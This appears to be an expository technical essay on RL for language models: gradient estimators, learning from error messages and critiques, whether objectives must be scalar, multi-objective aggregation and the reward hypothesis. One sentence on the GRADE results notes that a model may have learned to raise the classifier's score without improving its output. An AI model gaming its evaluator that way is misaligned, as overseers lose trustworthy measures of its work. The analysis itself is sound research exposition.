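Backpropagation can fail even when every derivative is correct. Engineers train some robots in differentiable simulators, which model physical motion and compute how the outcome would change with each setting. Suppose a simulated robot tries to throw a ball over a wall. It gets a reward of 1 if the ball clears the wall, which takes a speed of 10, and loses 0.01 for each unit of speed. The robot aims for a speed of 9, and its throws vary around that with a standard deviation of 1.

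For almost every throw, the derivative of the reward with respect to speed is −0.01, because a tiny increase in speed slightly increases the penalty for speed and doesn't change whether the ball clears the wall. Backpropagation would therefore train the robot to throw more and more gently. But the average reward has a slope of about +0.23, because aiming for a higher speed gets more of the throws over the wall. The individual derivatives are exact and have no variance, but they leave out the jump in reward at the wall. The score-function estimator is noisier but gives the right slope on average, because it compares the rewards of throws on both sides of the jump.

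Language models face this problem at every word, because a small change to the parameters shifts the words' probabilities but almost never changes which word a given random draw selects. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) explains that turning continuous noise into discrete choices typically has this effect, so the chain rule gives zero even though the true gradient is not zero.

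### Smoothing the choice of words

The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the choice of one word with a mixture of words. It builds on an exact method of sampling, in which the computer takes the score that the network gives to each word, adds random noise from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the word with the highest total. The relaxation uses the same totals but gives every word a weight:

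weight of a word = exp(its total / τ) / sum of exp(total / τ) over all words

The developer chooses τ, the temperature. If two words have totals of 1 and 0.5, their weights are about 62% and 38% at a temperature of 1, and 99.3% and 0.7% at a temperature of 0.1. The weights change smoothly with the network's scores, so a gradient can pass through them. The reward model then receives a blend of the numbers that represent the two words.

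A low temperature makes the blend more like real text but spoils the gradient. In this example, the slope of the first word's weight with respect to its score falls from 0.235 at a temperature of 1 to 0.066 at 0.1 and less than 0.001 at 0.05. A high temperature gives useful slopes, but for a task that differs from the real one. The straight-through estimator, a common compromise, uses a single real word to compute the reward and the blend to compute the gradient. Gourevitch and colleagues note that this often works well, although the gradient is biased.

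*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) tested these methods on a 4-billion-parameter language model. The model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. On 25,000 test reviews, the straight-through version averaged a reward of 0.763, compared with 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO. Gumbel-softmax without the straight-through estimator averaged only 0.590, and its gradients sometimes exploded. Its temperature fell only from 2.0 to about 1.8 during training, so it was learning from very blurred mixtures of words.

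Nel also reports that the straight-through version's gradient variance was more than 14 times lower than REINFORCE's, which fits the theory. However, the paper calls these figures variances in one place and standard deviations in another. If they are standard deviations, the variance was at least roughly 200 times lower.

The result is promising but comes from one small task. All the methods used the same learning rate for 250 updates, and REINFORCE hardly moved the model from its starting point, so it might have done better with larger steps. The test scores came from the same classifier as the training rewards, so the straight-through version may partly have learned to raise the classifier's score without improving the output, as the image models did. The method also needs a differentiable reward model with the same vocabulary as the policy, so the reward can't come directly from a unit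 test or a human reader.

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the evaluator's gradient without needing a differentiable path back to the policy. The evaluator is a language model that replies "true" or "false" to questions about an answer, such as whether medical advice meets a given criterion. The method computes how sensitive the verdict is to each token in the answer and divides the reward among the tokens accordingly. If a reward of 1 splits into 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over three tokens, each token gets credit for its own share and the shares of later tokens, so the three receive 1, 0.3 and 0.1. A version of GRPO then trains the policy on these amounts.

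The gradient here helps determine which tokens deserve credit, and the policy still learns from sampled text. On two medical datasets, ordinary GRPO needed 1.7 to 1.9 times as many training steps to reach the same performance as this method. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 32.2 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, before training, 39.5 after ordinary GRPO and 44.5 after this method. The evaluator was a frozen copy of the policy from before this training, so the improvement didn't depend on a stronger model's judgement.

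### The information in a pass or a fail

For many tasks, the reward has no gradient worth having, and an explanation of the failure would be more useful. Information theory gives a rough measure of how little a bare pass or fail contains. If a policy passes a fraction p of the time, the average information in each result, in bits, is:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, each result carries 1 bit of information. At 1%, it carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because failure is almost certain in advance. A pass carries 6.6 bits but happens about once in a hundred attempts, and each failure carries about 0.014, so a hundred attempts yield about 8 bits. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the noise in the gradient. It shows that when the pass rate p is low, a reliable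 estimate of even one component of the gradient can take on the order of 1/p attempts.

An error message can contain far more information than the reward alone. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) gives the example of a message that identifies a division by zero on line 73 and includes the input that caused it. If the program had 128 lines and the fault was equally likely to be in any of them, the line number alone would carry 7 bits.

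A single number can carry more information than a pass or fail. A whole-number mark from 0 to 1,023 can carry up to 10 bits, and a number with enough digits could encode the whole error message. But a policy-gradient update uses only the size of the number, so it would treat the encoded message as an extremely large or small reward. To use an explanation, the training method needs some way of reading it, such as a language model's existing ability to read text.

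### Learning from error messages and critiques

Hübotter and colleagues call their method self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Distillation normally means training one model to imitate the predictions of a stronger one. In SDPO, the stronger model is the policy itself with the feedback added to its prompt:

1. The policy answers a question, and the environment returns written feedback, such as an error message.
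2. The software gives the same model a new prompt containing the question and the feedback. In this role, the model is the "self-teacher".
3. The self-teacher doesn't write a new answer. The software runs the original answer through it and records the probabilities that it gives to the possible next tokens at each point.
4. Gradient descent moves the policy's own probabilities, without the feedback in the prompt, towards those of the self-teacher.

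In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes code that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the self-teacher assigns less probability to the part of the code that includes n and barely changes the probabilities of most other tokens. Suppose the policy gave the token "+1" a probability of 0.9 and the self-teacher gives it 0.1. The token's advantage is the natural logarithm of 0.1/0.9, or about −2.2, while a token to which the policy and the self-teacher give the same probability has an advantage of zero. GRPO would have given every token in the failed answer the same negative advantage, including the correct ones.

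Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The model then solved 48.8% of them, compared with 41.2% when trained with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Training used a random half of the tests and the final evaluation used all of them, so the figures measure learning on these problems more than transfer to new ones.

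Besides the explanation, SDPO could show the self-teacher a correct solution when another attempt at the same problem had succeeded. In a shorter comparison, accuracy reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. The method also depends on how well the model uses feedback, and with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

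Error messages are most valuable when there are no successes to learn from. Hübotter and colleagues also applied SDPO to individual problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving within 64 attempts. GRPO gets no signal on such a problem until its first success, but SDPO can learn from each failed attempt. It found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling from the unchanged model.

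Song and colleagues deal with feedback that is available during training but not when people use the model. In their first method, the policy answers a question, receives a critique and writes a second answer. Training then makes good second answers more likely as responses to the original question, without the critique. To score each second answer, the method subtracts the average reward of the first answers from its reward. If all four second answers are right but only one of the four first answers was, each second answer gets an advantage of 0.75. If the method subtracted the second answers' own average instead, all four would get zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the improvement.

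Their second method also trains the policy to predict the critique token by token, like ordinary text, so it can learn from every failed answer, even if the second attempt fails too. The table shows first-attempt results for a model with 8 billion parameters. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, the solver has to work out who is lying.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Learning from second answers | Predicting critiques |
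|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, a mathematics test | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench stories, marked from 1 to 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains on puzzles are very large, but the smaller model may have learned a good deal from its critic, a stronger model with 235 billion parameters. To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect. Learning from second answers then worked less well on both the puzzles and the mathematics, so the critiques had been useful for more than their verdicts.

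A better-informed teacher doesn't guarantee a better student, however. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that updates like SDPO's can lower the average reward even when the self-teacher earns more than the policy. For example, suppose there are three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Policy | Self-teacher | Policy after one update |
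|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 60% | 8.4% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 75% | 1% | 63.7% |
| Bad | 0 | 20% | 39% | 28.0% |

The self-teacher's average reward is 0.605 and the policy's is 0.425. An idealised SDPO update multiplies the policy's probability for each answer by a small power of the ratio of the self-teacher's probability to the policy's, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 0.1, the mediocre answer loses so much probability that the bad answer gains more than the excellent one, and the policy's average reward falls to 0.402. Moving every probability a tenth of the way to the self-teacher's would have raised that reward to 0.443.

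Agrawal and colleagues propose a method that does move the policy straight towards the teacher when the steps are small. It adapts DAgger, an older algorithm in which a learner acts and an expert shows what it should have done in the situations it reached. The policy writes an answer, and at each point in it, training raises each token's probability in proportion to the probability the teacher gives that token. A second term discourages early tokens that led to large disagreements with the teacher later. SDPO leaves this term out, so it can miss an early mistake whose effects appear only later in the answer. The new method can also learn from a human expert or an outside model that supplies only examples of what to write next, whereas SDPO needs the teacher's probabilities.

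On LiveCodeBench, the new method solved 48.2% of problems, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. The difference from GRPO was largest on 738 mathematics problems chosen because a 4-billion-parameter model had failed each one 512 times. Training on these problems with GRPO did not change the model's test scores, while the new method, given correct solutions as feedback, raised its scores on most tests.

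All of these methods still minimise a scalar loss, even though the feedback is text, so a scalar loss doesn't require a scalar evaluation. SDPO's loss at each point in an answer is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. If "+1" had only one alternative in the Python example, the divergence at that point would be about 1.76. SDPO adds up these values over the answer and follows the gradient of the total.

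Hübotter and colleagues also tried averaging SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in it received the same number, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still clearly better than GRPO. Written feedback was therefore useful even after averaging reduced it to one number per answer, because the model had processed the feedback first.

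## Where training needs a single number

An ordinary training run involves several numbers, one of which is the scalar loss. Whether the need for a scalar narrows AI objectives depends on which number a critic means and whether developers could do without it.

### Five places where a scalar can enter

The most familiar number is the score of one output, such as the 1 or 0 from a unit test. A task with several steps may have a score for each step. In *VETTA* (2026), a method for training language models to act as agents, the environment returns a scalar reward after every turn. Written feedback can replace these scores, as in the self-distillation methods.

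Developers then combine the rewards from different moments into a return, usually by adding them up. In *EPO* (2025), every reward before the last turn is zero, so the return is the final pass or fail. Discounting gives later rewards less weight, which builds a judgement about how much speed matters into the formula. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a success on the tenth turn gives the first turn a credit of about 0.63, and a success on the twentieth gives it only 0.38. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this a "length tax" because it trains the model to use fewer turns. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting deliberately to shorten a model's answers.

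The objective also averages over inputs and often over people. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, describe the single reward of early RLHF as the average human preference. If half the judges give an answer 10 and the other half give it 0, the average is 5, the same as if they had all given it 5.

The loss is a fourth scalar. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) writes PPO's loss as one sum over every token of every response in a batch, and the software backpropagates from that sum. Finally, developers who have trained several models often rank them by a single figure to find the best. *LamPO* (2026), for instance, compares training methods on four tests of mathematics and science and reports the average result.

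The update is a vector, so a model with seven billion parameters receives seven billion separate adjustments even when the evaluator returns only a reward of 1.

### The argument that the objective must be scalar

A careful version of the argument has three premises:

1. Each training step moves the parameters in one direction.
2. Such a direction is the gradient of some scalar function.
3. Choosing a best policy requires a complete ranking, in which any two policies are either equally good or one is better.

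The conclusion is that the objective must be scalar.

The first premise is true, since a network has only one set of parameters, but it does little to support the conclusion without the other premises. Two people sharing a car can only go one way at a time, yet they can agree on a route without agreeing on how to score each destination.

The second premise is trivially true of any single step. If the update is (2, 1), the function 2θ₁ + θ₂ has that gradient everywhere. A surrogate loss is similar, because software builds a new one from each batch of outputs. But the argument requires one function whose gradient gives the update at every point the parameters might reach.

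Calculus provides a test for whether such a function exists. For example, the function *x*²*y* has a slope of 2*xy* with respect to *x* and a slope of *x*² with respect to *y*. The first slope changes with *y* at a rate of 2*x*, and the second changes with *x* at the same rate. By the Clairaut–Schwarz theorem, these two rates, called mixed second derivatives, are equal for any function that is smooth enough. If an update rule gives unequal rates, it is not the gradient of any such function.

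### Discounted policy gradients

In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2020) applied this test to the update that most discounted policy-gradient methods use. The correct gradient of the discounted return contains two discounts. One reduces the value of rewards that arrive long after an action. The other multiplies the action's whole contribution to the gradient by γ^*t*, where *t* is the number of steps since the episode began. Most implementations leave out the second discount. With γ at 0.99, it would cut the contribution of an action 500 steps into the episode by more than 99%, so the later parts of long episodes would have very little effect on training.

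Their proof uses an agent that makes at most two choices. At the first, it continues with probability *p*₁ = sigmoid(θ₁), and otherwise the episode ends with no reward. At the second, it earns a reward of 1 with probability *p*₂ = sigmoid(θ₂). The discounted return is therefore γ*p*₁*p*₂ on average. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the slopes of the two probabilities, the updates are:

| | Entry for θ₁ | Entry for θ₂ |
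|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | γ*s*₁*p*₂ | γ*p*₁*s*₂ |
| Usual update | γ*s*₁*p*₂ | *p*₁*s*₂ |

In the usual update, the entry for θ₁ changes with θ₂ at a rate of γ*s*₁*s*₂, but the entry for θ₂ changes with θ₁ at a rate of *s*₁*s*₂. When both parameters are zero and γ is 0.9, the rates are about 0.056 and 0.063. They are equal only if γ is 1, so for any smaller γ the usual update is not the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas attribute the mismatch to the update leaving out part of the effect of the first choice, which also determines how often the agent reaches the second.

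Nota and Thomas examined all eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library, and found that every one, including PPO, used this update. Only one of the eight original papers pointed out the difference. They also constructed a task in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent has one parameter shared across all situations, so it has to favour the same action throughout. The first action earns 1 immediately and another 100 eventually, while always choosing the second earns nothing. But in one later situation, the second action has a larger immediate advantage than the first action has at the start, and the update does not account for how choosing the second action at the start prevents the agent from reaching that situation. Training therefore produces an agent that always chooses the second action.

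Such failures seem to be uncommon in practice, and later work explains some of the reasons. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the task, the usual update still reaches the highest possible discounted return if each action in each situation has its own parameter. This is compatible with the bad example, where all situations share one parameter. For more general policies, the paper shows that the error in the update's direction shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. *Understanding Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Wu, Shi and colleagues) also attributes the method's success partly to the small error when γ is close to 1. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which PPO did worse on some tasks with the missing discount restored.

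The second premise is therefore false as a general claim about training, but this helps critics of scalar objectives less than it might seem to. The rewards and the return in these examples were scalars from the start, and Wang and colleagues show that an update can maximise a scalar without being the gradient of any function.

The proof also doesn't cover training with γ equal to 1, which is common for language models. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) trained a reasoning model using PPO without discounting, and *EPO* also sets γ to 1. Some training of language-model agents still uses discounting. *ProCredit* reports that an earlier method, GiGPO, used 0.95 without testing alternatives. When ProCredit raised γ from 0.95 to 1, its task-completion scores rose by about 3, 10 and 13 points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, respectively.

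### Games in which the update goes round in circles

Two learners with different losses give a clearer counterexample, without discounting. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019), one learner controls *x* and has a loss of *xy*, while the other controls *y* and has a loss of −*xy*. Each learner follows the slope of its own loss with respect to the variable it controls, and the two slopes form the vector (*y*, −*x*). The first entry changes with *y* at a rate of 1, and the second changes with *x* at a rate of −1. These rates would be equal if the vector were the gradient of a single function, so no such function exists.

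Suppose the players start at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 and use a step size of 0.1. After one step they are at (1, 0.1), and after two at (0.99, 0.2). They keep circling (0, 0), where neither could do better by moving alone. With infinitely small steps they would trace a circle, but with steps of 0.1 they spiral slowly outwards. No shared loss could account for this movement, because a loss can't fall all the way round a circle and return to its starting value. The sum of the two losses is zero everywhere, so it can't account for the movement either.

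If both players had a loss of *xy*, the vector would be (*y*, *x*), which passes the test and is the gradient of *xy*. Game theorists call such cases potential games. Letcher and colleagues list several kinds of AI system that do not follow a single objective, including generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Researchers therefore have no single number to track training, and the two networks' losses are a poor guide to image quality.

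Training with several losses may also never settle. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020) proves that any reasonable algorithm for several interacting losses can, in some games, cycle or diverge to infinite losses. It suggests that researchers may sometimes have to accept a cycle as the solution, but not when it would make a self-driving car's predictions swing back and forth. These games show that a system can learn without a common scalar, though each learner still has its own.

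### What pass/fail training maximises

The second premise holds up much better for language models that learn from pass/fail rewards. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular methods follow the gradient of a scalar, even though their designers did not always start from one. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. REINFORCE maximises the average of *p* over the questions. Rejection sampling, which discards wrong answers and fine-tunes the model on the right ones, maximises roughly the average of log *p*. GRPO, in an idealised case with very large groups of answers, maximises the average of arcsin √*p*.

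The differences come from how the methods scale their updates. On average, REINFORCE follows the slope of *p*. Rejection sampling averages over correct answers only, which divides that slope by *p* and gives the slope of log *p*. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for pass/fail rewards is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This gives twice the slope of arcsin √*p*, and the step size can absorb the factor of 2. The table shows how much weight each method gives to a small improvement on a question, depending on how often the model already gets it right.

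| Method | Maximises the average of | Weight at *p* = 0.01 | Weight at *p* = 0.5 | Weight at *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| REINFORCE | *p* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | about log *p* | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO, idealised | arcsin √*p* | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |

The weight of 100 applies only if the developers keep sampling until they have enough correct answers. If they stop after 16 attempts, such a hard question usually yields nothing to learn from, and the weight falls to about 15.

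On a single question, the three functions rank policies in the same order, because all of them rise with *p*. Their rankings can differ when training has to trade success on one question for success on another. Suppose one policy answers an easy question correctly 80% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, while a second policy answers each correctly 44% of the time. The average of *p* is higher for the first policy (45% against 44%), but the second has the higher average of log *p* (−0.82 against −1.26) and of arcsin √*p* (0.725 against 0.714). Developers usually justify their choice of advantage as a way to reduce noise, but it also affects how training distributes success across questions.

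Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to *p* itself, and point out that a model that answered every question perfectly would maximise all of them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for log *p*, the standard objective in supervised learning, and introduces a method, MaxRL, that gets closer to it as the number of attempts per question grows. MaxRL differs from a method that maximises the average of *p* essentially only in how it averages passes and failures, but in an experiment with a small model that learned to solve mazes, it did better with 4 attempts per maze than the other method did with 128.

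A scalar objective exists here, though someone had to work it out afterwards. The debatable choice was more in the average over questions than in the score of any one answer.

### Improving several objectives without fixed weights

If developers have several differentiable objectives, they can compute a separate gradient for each and combine the gradients instead of the scores. For example, if two scores to be raised have gradients *g*₁ = (3, 0) and *g*₂ = (−1, 1), the sum of the gradients is (2, 1). A small step changes each score at a rate equal to the dot product of the step's direction and that score's gradient. A step along (2, 1) therefore raises the first score at a rate of 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6 but lowers the second, which changes at a rate of 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1.

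To find a better direction, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If *a* is the weight on *g*₁, the average is (4*a* − 1, 1 − *a*), and its squared length is smallest when *a* is 5/17. The update is then (3/17, 12/17). It improves the first objective at a rate of 3 × 3/17 = 9/17, and the second at −3/17 + 12/17, which is also 9/17. Li and colleagues prove that the rates are equal when the steps are small and every objective has a weight between 0 and 1.

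Other rules for combining the gradients are possible, and *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) treats them all as versions of one procedure. The gradients form the rows of a table called the Jacobian, and a rule called an aggregator turns the table into a single update. The paper's own aggregator adjusts each gradient just enough to stop it harming any objective, then averages the results. In this example, *g*₁ becomes (1.5, 1.5) and *g*₂ becomes (0, 1), so the update is (0.75, 1.25).

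| Rule | Update | Effect on first objective | Effect on second objective |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sum of gradients | (2, 1) | +6 | −1 |
| Shortest weighted average | (0.18, 0.71) | +0.53 | +0.53 |
| Quinton and Rey's aggregator | (0.75, 1.25) | +2.25 | +0.50 |

The two lower rows both improve every objective, but they divide the improvement very differently. A range of directions harms no objective, and the aggregator selects one of them.

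Each of these updates is still the gradient of a weighted sum of the objectives, if the weights are held constant for that step. Quinton and Rey use this to save memory. The software first computes the weights, then backpropagates through a single scalar. But the weights generally change between steps, so nobody has to decide the relative importance of the objectives beforehand.

"Equal improvement" depends on the units in which the developers measure each objective, so the method isn't neutral. If they multiply the first score by 10, its gradient becomes (30, 0) and the shortest average becomes about (0.03, 0.97). Measured in its original units, the first objective now improves a tenth as fast as the second. Li and colleagues see a similar problem when one gradient is much smaller than the others and dominates the update, so they rescale each gradient by its length before combining them.

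Quinton and Rey also tested whether training can work without averaging the loss over inputs. They trained small image classifiers on 1,024 images from each of six datasets, treating the loss on each image as a separate objective. Compared with ordinary averaging, their aggregator gave slightly better test accuracy on four datasets, slightly worse on one, and 73.0% against 68.5% on the sixth. The multiple-gradient algorithm did worse than averaging on all six, by 6 to 15 points on four and by about 23 and 28 on the other two. Once the network fits any one image almost perfectly, that image's gradient is close to zero, so the shortest average is too, and training nearly stops. The average loss is therefore convenient but not necessary, at least at this small scale.

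### Where the method stops

The multiple-gradient algorithm stops when some weighted average of the gradients is zero, because then no small step improves every objective. Researchers call such a point Pareto stationary. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, explain that being stationary is necessary but not sufficient for a point to lie on the Pareto front, where improving one objective always worsens another. Because a neural network's losses are irregular, training may stop at a point where a larger change would still improve every objective.

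The losses for politeness and frankness, (*w* − 1)² and (*w* − 3)², are simple enough to avoid that complication. Anywhere between *w* = 1 and *w* = 3, one slope is positive and the other negative, so some weighted average of them is zero. If training starts at *w* = 0, it raises *w* to 1 and stops there, where the politeness loss is 0 and the frankness loss is 4. If it starts at *w* = 5, it stops at 3, where the two losses are swapped. The balance between politeness and frankness therefore depends on the starting point, which nobody chose for that purpose.

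*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) proves that its method reaches a stationary point and describes the result as a "balanced trade-off". But *w* = 1 and *w* = 3 both meet the definition of a stationary point, so meeting it doesn't show that a trade-off is balanced.

The algorithm also doesn't minimise the sum of the losses. Hu and colleagues use the sum in their proof of convergence, because a step that increases none of the losses cannot increase their sum, but they stress that this doesn't make the sum the objective. In the politeness example, the sum is 4 at both stopping points and 2 at *w* = 2, which the algorithm would not reach from either starting point.

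Developers who want a particular point on the front need a further criterion for choosing it. Li and colleagues consider it a weakness of the multiple-gradient algorithm that it finds one solution without regard to anyone's preferences. They propose a second version that combines rescaled gradients instead of scores, but it again requires the user to set a weight for each objective.

### Choosing between trained models

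Choosing a best policy doesn't always need a complete ranking, contrary to the third premise. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that MaxRL was better than GRPO both at answering correctly on the first attempt and at finding at least one correct answer in many attempts. Anyone who cares about only those two abilities can choose MaxRL over GRPO without weighing one ability against the other.

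More often the results are mixed, if only slightly. In *LamPO*, the new method beat a rival called GSPO on three of four tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but lost the fourth by 42.86 to 42.91. If the better method must do at least as well on every test, neither is better. The average puts the new method ahead by 53.60 to 52.09, and few readers would object to that. An average of helpfulness and harmlessness would be harder to accept. Li and colleagues tested two versions of their method on the same dataset. One scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, and the other 7.67 and 6.81. Their results table includes an average, which favours the first version, although they had designed the training to avoid a fixed weighting of the two goals.

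Developers can also choose without averaging scores. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* rules out every discounted setting whose training accuracy is below that of the undiscounted run, then picks the remaining setting with the shortest answers. This procedure doesn't require anyone to decide how many words a percentage point of accuracy is worth. Similarly, a person could prefer the more harmless of two models without knowing how much extra helpfulness would have changed the decision.

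Choosing one model from a shortlist requires some way to decide, but not a complete ranking of every possible policy. Even a complete ranking can be expressed as a reward to maximise on average only if it satisfies further axioms, one of which rules out giving any value lexical priority over another.

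## Which goals one reward can express

Many reinforcement-learning researchers assume that one number is enough to state any goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this as the reward hypothesis in 2004. He proposed that we can understand any goal or purpose as an attempt to get the highest total reward on average, where each reward is a single number that the agent receives.

The claim that having a goal amounts to wanting the highest average return is much stronger than the claim that we can rank outcomes from best to worst.

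Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals the hypothesis holds for. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does, in order. Since actions often have uncertain results, the preferences also cover lotteries, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another. One reward can express the goal exactly when these preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s theory of expected utility, and the fifth concerns time.

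### The five axioms

Completeness requires a judgment on every pair of lotteries, either that one is better or that they are equally good. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) give the example of a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, which a person may have no common scale for comparing. Someone who thinks that neither is better and that they aren't equally good violates completeness. So do values that philosophers describe as being on a par.

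Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pie and pie to soup violates it. No scores could match these preferences, because the score for soup would have to be higher than itself.

Independence requires that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a limit on an average can violate independence. In a simplified version of their example, a taxi can drive fast, which scores 1 for speed and −1 for safety, or slowly, which scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety. The company wants the highest average speed score it can get without the average safety score falling below zero.

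Tossing a coin before each trip to decide between driving fast and slowly gives averages of 0.5 for speed and 0 for safety, which is acceptable. Always driving fast gives 1 and −1, which is unacceptable, so the company prefers the coin toss. Suppose each plan instead applies to a random half of the trips and the taxi drives slowly on the rest. The coin-toss plan then averages 0.25 for speed and 0.5 for safety, and the always-fast plan averages 0.5 and 0. Both are acceptable and the always-fast plan is quicker, so the company's preference reverses, even though both plans had the same slow trips added.

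Some attitudes to risk also violate independence. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between a certain £1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first case and the chance of £5 million in the second. But the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of £1 million removed from each, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of £1 million too. Ordinary caution about money is compatible with independence, because a utility function can give the second million less value than the first.

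Allais's pattern could be read as a goal or as a mistake. Bowling and colleagues respond to the research on human irrationality by separating people's goals from how they pursue them. *Three Dogmas* treats sensitivity to risk, which the axiom rules out, as something a designer might reasonably want.

Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Lexical priority violates this. Suppose A is a profit of £10 with nobody hurt, B is a profit of £5 with nobody hurt, and C is a fatal accident. If avoiding the accident has absolute priority, any mixture that includes a chance of C is worse than B, however small the chance. With no chance of C, the mixture is simply A, which is better than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

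Under the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same step before two different futures may shrink the difference in value between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, but can't reverse their order. If one future is worth 10 and another 4, adding a first step with a reward of 1 and a γ of 0.5 makes the totals 6 and 3. Someone who prefers Italian food to Thai for dinner, but prefers Thai after an Italian lunch, violates the axiom because lunch reverses the order.

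Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward and a discount for each step such that ranking lotteries by average utility reproduces the preferences, where:

utility of a step and what follows = reward for the step + γ × utility of what follows

The reward here is Markov, meaning it depends only on the agent's latest experience. The discount can differ between steps, and a discount of 0 ends an episode. The preferences determine the rewards except for their unit, so the developer can double all the rewards but can't change just one.

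Without the fifth axiom, a single reward still works if it can depend on the whole history. The reward for a step is then the utility of the history after it minus the utility before it. If a letter is worth 3 and another paragraph makes it worth 5, the reward for adding that paragraph is 2. However, computing the reward may require a complete memory of what has happened. This matters for a robot that gets a reward at every step, but much less for a language model whose evaluator reads the whole answer before scoring it. For that kind of training, only the four older axioms restrict what a scalar reward can express.

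### Ranking outcomes and measuring them

One number can express lexical priority perfectly well when nothing depends on chance. Suppose a company ranks four outcomes first by whether anyone is injured, and then by profit. Two different sets of scores give the same ranking:

| Outcome | First set of scores | Second set of scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| No injury, high profit | 4 | 1,000 |
| No injury, low profit | 3 | 50 |
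| Injury, high profit | 2 | 2 |
| Injury, low profit | 1 | 1 |

The same method works for any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes. The worst outcome gets 1, the next worst gets 2, and so on, and tied outcomes get the same number.

With infinitely many outcomes, a single score can't always reproduce a ranking. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no score reproduces the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. If each pair is a level of safety and a level of profit, this order always ranks higher safety first and counts profit only when safety is exactly equal. Suppose a score could reproduce it. At every level of safety, a profit of 1 would score higher than a profit of 0, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels of safety couldn't overlap, because everything at the higher level would score above everything at the lower one.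 Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so every level of safety would have a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such score can exist.

Debreu's result is not much of an obstacle in practice, because a computer can represent only finitely many values. If safety is a whole number and profit is a whole number from 0 to 999, then 1,000 × safety + profit gives exactly the lexicographic order.

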